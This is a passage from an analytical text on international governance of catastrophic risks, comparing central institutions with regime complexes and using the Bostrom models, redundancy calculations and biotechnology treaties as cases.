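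Cihon and colleagues also give the counterargument that only powerful actors can send people to every forum. A single institution makes lobbying cheaper for everyone, including campaigners who could afford one office in Geneva but not six around the world. A rich lobby in a regime complex also does not need to capture every institution. For example, American companies that disliked WIPO's approach to patents got the rules they wanted by having the subject moved to trade talks.

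Whether one central institution is easier to capture than several separate ones probably depends on how unequal the lobbies are and whether outsiders can see what the institutions do. A central body that publishes its advisers' financial interests might resist pressure better than several obscure committees. But if a central body met in secret, whoever captured it would control the whole subject.

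### How often international organizations die

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that large global organizations collapsed less often than small ones, which suggests that central institutions may not be especially brittle. The study covers 561 organizations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. It leaves out bodies that other organizations created. By 2015, 218 of the 561 (39 percent) had died.

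An organization counted as dead if its members had dissolved it, its treaty had expired, it had merged into another body, a successor with a substantially different membership or mandate had replaced it, or it had shown no activity for more than ten years. Successors replaced 61 of the dead organizations, governments dissolved 58, and 48 became inactive. Another 40 merged with or joined other bodies, and only four expired. About half died within twenty years of their founding.

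Twenty-eight percent of organizations with a global membership died, compared with 41 percent of regional ones. Nine of the 12 European organizations that existed when the First World War began died during the war or the decade after it, compared with four of the 25 global ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that an organization with many different members remains useful to some of them during a crisis. But she warns that successful organizations also attract members, so a large membership may be partly a result of success.

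Survival also varied with an organization's purpose. When Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted only organizations that ended without a successor or merger, security bodies ended at nearly twice the rate of economic ones, and technical or scientific bodies at about half that rate. An institution for a dangerous technology would be partly technical and partly a security body, because its inspectors would do technical work while governments argued about their own security.

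Later research is consistent with the advantage of size. *The Death of Major International Organizations* reports that major organizations die at considerably lower rates than minor ones, and identifies 21 deaths of major organizations since 1815. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's follow-up, *What Kills International Organizations?*, names external shocks as a leading cause. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that organizations are more likely to die when a larger share of members leave, but tend to survive when a dominant regional power leaves. Many of those powers return, often after reforms.

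### Organizations that meet but achieve little

Survival is a poor measure of usefulness, because an organization can keep its offices long after it has stopped achieving anything. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to count such cases among 70 international economic organizations between 1948 and 2013, all of which aimed at free trade among their members. Gray used a standard economic model to predict how much the members should trade, given the size of their economies, the distances between them, and any shared borders, languages or colonial ties, then compared the prediction with actual trade and checked whether the organization was still active.

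| Category | Activity in a given year | Trade among members | Share of cases across years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | At least one meeting | At or above the prediction | About 52% |
| Zombie | Some activity | Below the prediction | Nearly 38% |
| Dead | None, or no longer listed | Not considered | About 10% |

An organization could move between categories. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, stopped holding full meetings in 1994 and held one again in 2012, after the Arab Spring.

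The measure is rough because trade can fall short for reasons outside a secretariat's control, and an apparent zombie may be doing other useful work. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, did little to free trade but became an important peacekeeper. Gray (2026) argues in the policy brief *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* that stagnation need not mean failure, because an organization that keeps meeting preserves legal authority and experience that governments may need later.

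Neither study measured centralization, so neither can show whether it makes institutions more or less brittle. Many of the organizations in Gray's sample overlapped with others in the same region, so their poor record counts at least as much against regime complexes as against a central institution. Gray had expected competition between similar organizations to weaken them, but the number of competitors had no clear effect in her main results. Organizations did better when their staff had real authority and worked in cities where skilled people were willing to live. The findings give more reason to worry that a central institution would survive without working than that it would collapse.

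### Breadth against depth

It is hard for a treaty to have both many members and strict rules, because stricter rules give more governments a reason to stay out. This is a bigger problem for a central institution than for a small club, since a central institution is meant to bring all the important states under the same rules. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central body for AI would probably have to restrict its membership or weaken its rules.

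George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave a more general reason for pessimism in 1996. They argued that governments may obey most treaties without much enforcement because most treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. Other scholars had taken this record of compliance as good news. Downs and his co-authors defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. A deep agreement gives each member more to gain by cheating while the others comply, so it needs stronger penalties. Good compliance with shallow treaties therefore does not show that governments would obey a deep one.

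This reasoning is hard to test because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the treaty. Gray found only weak evidence that economic organizations with more ambitious plans were more likely to die.

Suppose ten states differ in the strictest rule they will accept. State 1 accepts strictness up to 1, state 2 up to 2, and so on to state 10. We can measure what an agreement achieves by adding up the strictness of the rule each member adopts. A common rule of strictness *s* attracts 11 − *s* states, so its total is *s*(11 − *s*).

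| Strictness of the common rule | States that join | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

No common rule achieves a total above 30. If each state has its own tier, set at the most it will accept, all ten take part and the total is 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55. Even two tiers, with a rule of strictness 4 for states 4 to 7 and one of strictness 8 for states 8 to 10, raise the total to 16 + 24 = 40.

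The gain from tiers shrinks if states care what the others do. Suppose no state will go more than 3 above the least strict of the ten, counting a state outside the agreement as 0. With tiers, state 1 accepts strictness 1, so no state goes above 4 and the total is 34. The best total under a common rule is 24, because the rule must either have strictness 1 or leave out at least one state, which limits the others to 3.

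The example does not require ten institutions, because one treaty can set different obligations for different members. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, gives developing countries more time to phase out chemicals. Michael Gilligan argued in 2004 that the conflict between breadth and depth comes largely from assuming that every member must follow the same policy. The calculation is therefore an argument against uniform rules more than against central organizations. It also assumes that each state's effort adds to the total, which is wrong when the level of danger depends on the least careful state.

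### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is Cihon and colleagues' main example of depth sacrificed for breadth. Its negotiators expected the US Senate to reject a treaty with binding limits on emissions. To let President Obama join without a Senate vote, they had each government choose its own target and report on its progress, with no penalty for missing the target. In the final hours, American officials insisted that one clause say rich countries "should" cut emissions rather than "shall".

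Nearly every country joined, and the agreement entered into force in less than a year. The concession to the United States brought less than other countries had hoped. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, while the weaker terms continued to apply to everyone else.

The Kyoto Protocol had made the opposite choice, setting binding targets for fewer countries, and its results were not clearly better. The United States never joined, and Canada, which was set to miss its target by a wide margin, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Canada's exit fits the argument of Downs and his co-authors, since the protocol had deep commitments but no penalties strong enough to hold a member to them.

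A smaller group can sometimes include a country that a comprehensive treaty would deter. Some researchers credit the Asia-Pacific Partnership with getting around the deadlock in the UN climate talks, because it obtained promises from governments that Kyoto did not bind. But this decentralized approach produced another shallow agreement, this time with few members. The promises were voluntary, and the partnership closed in 2011.

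Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suggested in 1998 that the most willing states could instead begin with a strict agreement and admit others as they became ready to accept its terms. The European Union grew roughly this way. The approach suits clubs whose benefits attract newcomers, but it works less well if the most dangerous states see no reason to apply.

### Designs meant to avoid these problems

Treaty drafters have several ways to keep an institution adaptable. Cihon and colleagues mention regular renegotiation, modular expansion, rules based on broad principles, and sunset clauses, which end an agreement on a set date unless its members renew it. They write that such approaches have often succeeded, but the evidence consists of individual treaties, some of them encouraging, and they give no count of successes and failures.

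The Montreal Protocol is the best example of regular revision. In 1987 its members agreed that industrialized countries would halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they decided to phase out the chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Scientific panels advised the members, and majority voting let them tighten limits without a new round of ratifications each time, though cheap substitutes also helped. The Paris Agreement also schedules revisions, with new national targets due every five years, but most governments missed the February 2025 deadline.

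The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not the chemical appears on its lists. This broad rule kept the convention from becoming outdated. It covered the nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018, which was not on the lists. The lists, which determine what companies must declare and what inspectors routinely check, took much longer to update. Members added that family of chemicals in 2019, the first time they had changed the lists.

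A modular treaty has a common framework and separate protocols that members can accept or refuse, which makes it easier to join. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works like this, and a state has to accept only two protocols to join. In 1995 its members added a ban on lasers designed to blind people, before armies had used them widely. But adding a protocol takes consensus, so any member can block one, which is why the convention has moved so slowly on autonomous weapons.

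Sunset clauses force governments to reconsider, but they can also end a useful agreement. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons had a fixed term and could be extended only once. The two governments extended it in 2021, and it expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, which gave states without nuclear weapons some leverage. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for promises that included stronger reviews. After that, they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse when they thought the nuclear powers were breaking those promises.

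A critical-mass agreement takes effect once enough states have joined to cover most of an activity. In December 1996 a group of WTO members agreed to abolish tariffs on computers and related products, provided that countries with about 90 percent of world trade in those products took part. They reached the threshold within months, and the remaining countries traded too little to undermine the agreement. Cihon and colleagues report a similar proposal for military AI, with separate treaties on testing, liability and limits on use, so that powerful states could accept some without accepting all.

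Such a threshold also gives bargaining power to any state whose membership is needed to reach it. Russia was in that position with the Kyoto Protocol. It secured the European Union's support for its application to join the WTO in May 2004 and ratified the protocol that autumn.

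## How catastrophic stakes change the comparison

The agreement to abolish tariffs on computers could leave out a tenth of the trade because the countries outside it were too small to undermine it. The same coverage of the world's laboratories would be too low for a ban on a dangerous experiment if one accident could start a pandemic. Much of the evidence on central institutions and regime complexes comes from trade and the environment, where governments can tolerate some failures and usually have time to correct them.

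The findings there about bargaining probably carry over to catastrophic technologies, since governments also shop for forums and stay out of strict treaties when the subject is weapons. The case for trial and error carries over less well. Keohane and Victor, like Ostrom, favour many separate experiments partly because governments can copy the successes and drop the failures, but a lesson learned from a global disaster would come too late.

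A good record is also weaker evidence that an institution works when the disaster it guards against is rare. An institution with a 1 percent chance each year of letting a catastrophe happen has about a 60 percent chance of getting through 50 years without one. Its officials may never find out about their near misses, whereas trade officials see their mistakes often enough to learn from them.

How far the objection to trial and error applies depends on what counts as a catastrophe. In *A safe governance space for humanity*, Fisher and Sandberg (2022) include any event likely to harm tens of millions of people or cost trillions of dollars. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) set the threshold at the death of a tenth of the world's population. COVID-19 easily passed the lower threshold but fell far short of the higher one, and governments could still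 learn from it. The objection applies fully only to disasters that would leave few people or governments able to try again.

### Total effort, best effort and the weakest link

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods, meaning benefits that people in every country enjoy whether or not they paid for them, by whose effort determines the result. Limiting climate change depends on total effort, so a tiny country can refuse to cut its emissions without much effect. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, because one successful mission protects everybody. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, since the virus could spread again from any country that had not stopped it.

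Suppose five countries make efforts of 9, 7, 6, 5 and 1, for a total of 28. If the least careful country raises its effort from 1 to 4, the total rises by about a tenth and the best effort stays at 9, but the weakest effort quadruples. If the leading country adds those 3 units instead, the total rises by the same amount but the weakest effort stays at 1.

Real problems are often less extreme. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) studies "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest effort matters most, and "better-shot" goods, where the largest does. In both cases, the other efforts still count. Watching for new diseases is probably a weaker-link good, because a country with poor clinics may miss an outbreak that its neighbours still detect.

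Each catastrophic technology involves several tasks, which can be of different kinds. Barrett wrote before AI was a major subject of diplomacy, and some of the placements below are debatable.

| Technology | Total effort | Best effort | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Reducing the number of warheads | Developing better ways to detect secret tests | Guarding plutonium and enriched uranium |
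| Chemical weapons | Destroying stockpiles | Finding antidotes | Controlling sales of the ingredients |
| Engineered organisms | Limiting the number of risky experiments | Inventing a vaccine | Keeping every high-risk laboratory safe |
| Deliberate cooling of the planet | Cutting emissions, so that fewer governments want to try it | Research on side effects | Restraint by every state able to do it |
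| Advanced AI | Reducing everyday misuse | Finding a safety method that others can copy | Restraint by every developer able to build a dangerous system |

Barrett treats mutual restraint, where states agree on what not to do, as a separate kind of problem. But here it belongs with weakest-link problems, because one violation may be enough to cause the disaster.

A best-effort task needs one capable funder more than it needs a universal organization. Work on asteroids follows this pattern. According to Rhodes and Kemp, a UN committee is at the centre, but experts in national space agencies and research institutes do most of the work. Rhodes and Kemp think the arrangement works well technically, though it could suffer if a major partner withdrew. Best-effort tasks can go undone because each country able to pay would rather another country paid.

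A club of the largest contributors can achieve a good deal on total-effort tasks. Weakest-link tasks are harder for a club because the danger may come from a country outside it. In the earlier example of ten states with different limits, nine strict states gain little safety if the tenth accepts almost no rules. A modest rule that all ten follow may be better than a strict rule that one rejects.

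This is an argument for universal coverage, which a central institution doesn't guarantee. The World Health Organization led the campaign against smallpox, but national health services did most of the vaccinating. How much an international body can help also depends on why a link is weak. It can send equipment and trainers to a poor country whose laboratories are unsafe, but it has much less to offer when a government knows the danger and has chosen to accept it, as North Korea showed when it expelled the nuclear inspectors.

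### Redundant checks and separate routes to disaster

Cihon and colleagues claim that a regime complex fails badly only if all its parts break down at once. This applies only when the parts do the same job, and even then the complex offers less protection if one event can disable them all.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five institutions each have an independent 10 percent chance of failing during some period. If they are redundant checks on the same danger, the probability that all five fail is 0.00001. If each alone guards a separate route to disaster, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

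If there is also a 2 percent chance of an event that disables all five at once, such as a quarrel between the great powers that fund them, the redundant checks fail with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00001, or about 2 percent. This is about two thousand times the earlier figure.

| Arrangement | Independent failures only | With a 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One institution, one danger | 10% | 11.8% |
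| Two redundant institutions | 1% | 3.0% |
| Three redundant institutions | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Five redundant institutions | 0.001% | 2.0% |
| Five institutions, each guarding a separate route | 41% | 42% |

Redundancy still helps a great deal, but nearly all the benefit comes from the second and third institutions. After that, making the institutions less alike, for instance by giving them different funders, staff and methods, is more useful than adding more of them.

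Reviewers who share a mistaken assumption can all miss the same error, just as reviewers who share a funder can. Before the American Castle Bravo test in 1954, scientists predicted that the bomb would release 6 megatons of energy, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would react. Both kinds reacted, and the bomb released 15 megatons. Five review panels would all have approved the calculation if they had shared that assumption.

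The calculation also supports centralization, but only when the stakes are catastrophic. Suppose one central institution guards all five routes and has a 10 percent chance of failing on all of them together. On average it leaves half a route open, the same as five separate institutions. If the harm is repairable and adds up route by route, the two arrangements are equally good. But if a single open route can cause an irreversible disaster, the central institution is much safer, with a 10 percent chance of disaster against 41 percent. This assumes that one organization can do five jobs as reliably as five specialists can each do one, which Juma and other opponents of a world environmental agency would dispute. Still, even if the central institution were four times as likely to fail as each specialist, it would be slightly safer.

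The European Union's nuclear inspectors and the IAEA's check much of the same material, so one can catch what the other misses. The four agreements that bear on an engineered microbe mostly do different jobs, so they provide less of this backup. The WTO's patent rules, for example, will not stop a weapon if the Biological Weapons Convention fails to.

The same five institutions can lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it, depending on their rules. If a risky project needs approval from all five, they are redundant checks, since any one of them can stop it. But if one approval is enough, the project's backers can go to the most lenient institution, and each institution is another way for a dangerous project to get approved.

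### When one actor's mistake is enough

The formula behind the 41 percent also appears in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). The paper considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, and each member may misjudge whether the action would do more good than harm. If *p* is the chance that one member mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* members does so is 1 − (1 − *p*) to the power *N*. A harmful action therefore becomes more likely as more people gain the ability to take it.

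In their main example, each member's estimate is the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single member goes ahead by mistake about 16 percent of the time. With four members, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent. They also imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet with aerosols. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is about 97 percent.

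Nobody in the model is selfish, which separates the curse from the free-driver problem. In a real case, though one that killed nobody, a landowner named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so earlier. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Members can share what they know, or each can demand stronger evidence before acting because somebody is likely to be too optimistic. They can also agree to follow a majority vote. Under the assumptions above, at least one of five members would take a harmful action 58 percent of the time, but a majority would vote for it only about 3 percent of the time.

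Such a vote needs a common procedure, but not necessarily a permanent organization. In 1974 a group of American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They kept to the pause until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975. National laws help less, because scientists can work in whichever country is most favourable to the research.

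Requiring unanimous approval creates the opposite problem. If a beneficial action has a value of +1 and all five members must approve it, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is again 58 percent. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the UN Security Council as an example. Redundant checks have the same problem, since five institutions that can each stop a dangerous experiment can also each stop a useful vaccine. A majority vote makes both kinds of mistake rare, but a larger majority may be justified where a wrong approval can't be undone and a wrong refusal only causes delay.

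The model assumes that members make independent mistakes and care about the common good, but a government that expects to profit from an action has less reason to accept being outvoted. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* mainly objects to the advice to conform on the grounds that dissidents and whistleblowers have often done good by acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this history but answer that successes may be easier to remember, and that strong pressure to conform may have offset the curse in the past. Either way, the case for a collective decision is strongest for the few actions whose effects are global and hard to reverse.

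### What the existing institutions leave out

Good institutions elsewhere do not close a route to catastrophe that nobody guards. Rhodes and Kemp looked for such gaps by mapping the institutions for eight hazards, such as nuclear war and asteroid impacts, and for two underlying problems, inequality and ecological collapse. Their chapter reprints their January 2020 report from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

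Three areas each had a substantial cluster of institutions: nuclear war, climate change, and pandemics together with biological and chemical weapons. Catastrophic uses of AI, deliberate cooling of the planet, and very large volcanic eruptions had little beyond expert networks, voluntary efforts, and rules written for other purposes. No central body had the power to coordinate responses across these risks or to look for new risks.

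Institutional attention did not follow the size of the risk. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that a super-volcano erupts about once in 17,000 years, while an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe strikes about once in several hundred thousand. Yet international arrangements for asteroids were much better than those for super-volcanoes. Staffing for weapons treaties was similarly uneven. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had about 500 staff, while the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention had three.

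Well-covered subjects also had gaps. Climate institutions concentrated on the most likely amount of warming and had no procedure for a sudden collapse, such as that of an ice sheet. The UN's main framework for disasters dealt with ordinary natural hazards. Rhodes and Kemp recommend exploring "tail risk treaties", whose obligations would grow quickly once agreed warning signs appeared. Governments might accept such a treaty more readily than a strict one today, because they would expect never to face the heavier obligations. But they would then have a strong incentive to dispute the warning signs.

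The map supports more coordination, but not a single organization for every danger. Its original edition makes even a UN-wide coordinating body conditional on finding areas where action against one risk could worsen another. The map also shows only institutional coverage in 2019, which is a poor guide to safety. Climate change had some of the most extensive institutions on the map, yet Rhodes and Kemp judged that these had not put the world on course to avoid dangerous warming.

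Kreienkamp and Pegram (2020), in *Governing Complexity*, attribute the trouble to institutional design. They distinguish complicated risks from complex ones, such as climate breakdown and some forms of advanced AI, and argue that existing institutions are unfit for the complex ones. Engineers can predict how a complicated system such as a passenger jet will behave by studying each part. In a complex system such as a financial market, participants react to one another, and a small shock can spread in ways that nobody planned. The paper's proposed design principles for global governance are meant to cope with instability and surprise.

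This is a useful warning about the redundancy calculation, since reactions that spread through a system are one way separate failures stop being independent. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, raise the same concern about AI, pointing to its growing connections with critical infrastructure. The warning is less useful for choosing between one institution and many. Several institutions can each try something different when surprises occur, but a failure that spreads from power grids to hospitals to banks is easier to miss if no institution is watching all three.

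### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The strongest premise for central control comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, because they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

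Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

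Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability, and they do not all make an equally good case for a central institution.

| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | What a central institution could add |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nuclear bombs | Individuals or small groups can destroy cities | Pressure and help for every state to police its own territory |
| Safe first strike | A powerful state gains by attacking before its rival does | Inspections and guarantees that reduce the fear of attack |
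| Worse global warming | Vast numbers of small, profitable actions add up to a disaster | Limits that bind everyone |
| An experiment with a hidden danger | Everyone agrees to go ahead and is wrong | Little, unless its experts notice what others missed |

If nuclear bombs were easy to make, stopping almost everybody from building one wouldn't be enough. To show what adequate policing might look like, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that computers monitor for suspicious behaviour. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. States would do the monitoring, but the system would protect everyone only if every state had it, which makes this a weakest-link problem.

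The argument for central control has three steps: a black ball exists and somebody will eventually draw it; only much stronger policing and global governance could prevent the resulting disaster; and a central institution is the way to provide them. Bostrom calls the first step an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

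On the second step, Bostrom considers milder measures. Governments, funders and scientists could delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as better detection of disease outbreaks. They could also restrict access to materials or screen the people who work in certain laboratories. He thinks, probably rightly, that such measures are worthwhile but would not protect against every black ball.

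The third step is the weakest. Bostrom says the world needs a reliable way to solve coordination problems where vital security interests are at stake. A single institution might provide it, but so might a firm agreement among the great powers, with several bodies to carry it out. Experience with nuclear and chemical inspections suggests that the agreement is harder to get than the bodies to carry it out.

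### A central body as a single point of failure

Bostrom says almost nothing about the disadvantages of stronger policing and global governance, though he notes that this doesn't mean they are small. The main disadvantage is that an institution powerful enough to stop every dangerous project would be dangerous too. Its leaders could use it against political opponents, or a great power could take control of it. If it made a serious mistake, no other institution would have the authority or information to correct it.

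Abuse might also be irreversible. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a world government would make lasting totalitarian rule more likely, because the example of freer and richer countries abroad had helped bring down totalitarian regimes, and under a world government no such countries would exist. Intrusive surveillance meant to prevent mass destruction could also anger some people into wanting to cause it.

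In the earlier calculation, five separate institutions left a 41 percent chance of disaster and one central institution left 10 percent. If lasting abuse by the central institution would be as bad as the disaster, and the two risks are independent, the central institution is still safer as long as the chance of abuse is below about 34 percent. That threshold falls as institutions become more reliable. If each institution, including the central one, has only a 1 percent chance of failing, the separate institutions leave a risk of about 5 percent, and the central institution is worse if the chance of abuse is above roughly 4 percent.

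The danger of abuse depends on the institution's powers. The nuclear and chemical inspectorates can't use force, so a corrupt director could embarrass a country or overlook a violation but could not rule anybody. The same limits left them unable to stop North Korea or Syria. Stopping those governments would have required an institution with much greater powers, and other governments would have had to trust whoever controlled it.

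Splitting powers among several bodies reduces the risk that one group will seize control of everything, as it does within a country. One body could inspect, another could decide whether a state had broken the rules, and national governments could keep the means of enforcement. But each extra body would also give a guilty government's allies another place to block action.

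## Biotechnology: many rules and no central inspector

Governments have divided authority over biotechnology among many bodies, and almost none of them can inspect a laboratory. In *International Governance of Biotechnology* (2010), Catherine Rhodes found more than thirty international agreements, codes and sets of standards that applied to the field, on subjects from weapons and disease to trade and ethics. Different organizations had written them for different purposes, often without treating biotechnology as a single subject. Rhodes concluded that they did not form a coherent whole, and that poorer countries would struggle to carry out so many obligations.

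### The rules by function

| Purpose | Institution | Main duty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), 1972 | Never develop, make or keep biological weapons | Nobody; members are supposed to exchange annual reports, but many send none |
| Weapons | UN Security Council Resolution 1540, 2004 | Pass and enforce laws that keep such weapons from terrorists and other private groups | A committee that reviews governments' reports |
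| Weapons | Australia Group, 1985 | License exports of listed germs and equipment | Each member's own officials |
| Health | International Health Regulations, revised 2005 | Tell the WHO within 24 hours about a possible international emergency | Governments assess themselves; outside reviews are voluntary |
| Environment | Cartagena Protocol (the Biosafety Protocol), 2000 | Get a country's consent before first shipping it a modified organism for release | A committee that mostly gives advice |
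| Environment | Nagoya Protocol, 2010 | Get consent to use a country's genetic resources, and share the benefits | National authorities |
| Trade | WTO agreements | Base health restrictions on imports on a scientific risk assessment | Dispute panels, backed by trade sanctions |
| DNA orders | Company and national screening schemes | Check what customers order and who they are | Mostly the companies |

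The WTO has the strongest enforcement of these institutions, though preventing a catastrophe is not its job.

Some of the rules complement each other. Resolution 1540 binds every state, including those outside the BWC, and deals directly with private groups, which the BWC reaches only through its members' laws. The WTO presumes that a national health rule is acceptable if it follows the standards of three other bodies, which cover food safety, animal health and plant pests. Other rules cause disputes. Developing countries have long complained that the Australia Group's export controls deny them technology that the BWC encourages its members to share.

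DNA screening is the newest part of the complex. Companies make DNA to order from a written sequence, so a customer could in principle obtain parts of a dangerous virus without handling the virus. Several large suppliers agreed in 2009 to check orders against databases of dangerous sequences. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), founded in Geneva in 2024, develops common standards and tools for this screening. The US government issued its own framework, which also covers sales of machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the framework.

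Screening DNA orders is a weakest-link problem, because a customer refused by one supplier can try another. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that, in a test approved by the FBI, they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers and received them from 36. No international agreement requires suppliers to screen orders, so this failure comes from a gap in the rules.

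### Why the weapons convention has no inspectors

The BWC's negotiators left out inspections because the Soviet Union would not accept them, and the United States and Britain preferred a ban without inspectors to no ban. President Nixon had already ended the American weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought biological weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused has a veto if it is a permanent member. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, accusing the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

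Biological weapons are also hard to inspect for. Nuclear inspectors can measure plutonium, but someone with a vial of bacteria can grow a large stock in days, using the same equipment that makes vaccines. The BWC bans germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, so inspectors would often have to judge what a laboratory intended to do with its samples.

Governments tried to add inspections after the Cold War, when defectors had exposed the Soviet programme and UN inspectors had uncovered one in Iraq. A group of experts studied 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that a combination of them could be useful. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare certain laboratories and factories, receive visits, and accept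 investigations of suspected violations. A new organization similar to the OPCW would have run the system.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said further changes could not fix it. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a secret programme and that their visits could expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The BWC's members decide by consensus, and they have not resumed the talks.

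The American objections had some technical merit, since a secret laboratory could be small and easy to hide. The negotiations failed because a great power, the United States, rejected the result. Overlap between institutions had little to do with it, since the negotiators had one forum, one draft and most of the important countries taking part.

In 2006 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to create a support unit with three staff, mainly to organize meetings and circulate reports. In 2022 they added a fourth post and set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the group made progress in August 2026 on a mechanism for reviewing new science. Members still disagreed sharply over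 controls on transfers of materials and technology, largely the old argument about export controls. They had five negotiating days left to finish a report for the review conference in 2027. The report would contain only recommendations, which any member could block at the conference.

### A trade ruling on modified crops

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO that the European Communities had stopped approving genetically modified products. The Europeans argued, among other things, that the WTO panel should interpret trade rules in light of the Cartagena Protocol, which lets a country refuse a modified organism when the science on its risks is incomplete. The case therefore tested what happens when two regimes cover the same shipment and there is no agreement on which takes precedence.

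In its September 2006 report, the panel decided that it did not have to take the Cartagena Protocol into account, because many WTO members had not joined it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take account of other international rules "applicable in the relations between the parties", and the panel took "the parties" to mean every WTO member, including those not involved in the dispute. None of the three complainants had ratified the protocol either, so the Europeans would probably have lost this argument even if "the parties" had meant only those in the dispute.

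The panel's reasoning matters more for other treaties. That same year, a study group of the UN's International Law Commission, led by Martti Koskenniemi, objected that this reasoning would exclude almost every other treaty from WTO cases, because hardly any of them have the same members as the WTO.

The Europeans lost the case mainly because of delay. The panel found that they had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, and that six countries had banned approved products without a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether modified crops were safe, or whether governments could require approval before sale. The Cartagena Protocol generally gives an importing country 270 days to decide, so it probably could not have excused a four-year standstill.

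The ruling supports Alter and Raustiala's view that a complainant benefits when no rule settles which regime takes priority. The complainants took the case to the institution whose rules they had accepted and whose judgments were enforceable. The victory changed less than they had hoped. The EU resumed approvals, but European farmers still grow few modified crops, and since 2015 EU members have been able to ban growing them for reasons other than safety.

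### Who owns a virus

For about half a century, countries had sent influenza viruses to a network of WHO laboratories without asking for anything in return. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu that had by then killed more people there than in any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford. Indonesia defended its decision by citing the principle, in the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), that states control their own genetic resources.

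Those who drafted the CBD were thinking of plants and animals that countries wanted to conserve, not of viruses. But the health rules didn't clearly contradict Indonesia's position. The International Health Regulations require governments to share information about an outbreak, and lawyers disagreed about whether this included samples. Under the WHO's own guidance, laboratories were supposed to ask the supplying country before passing on its viruses, and some had not.

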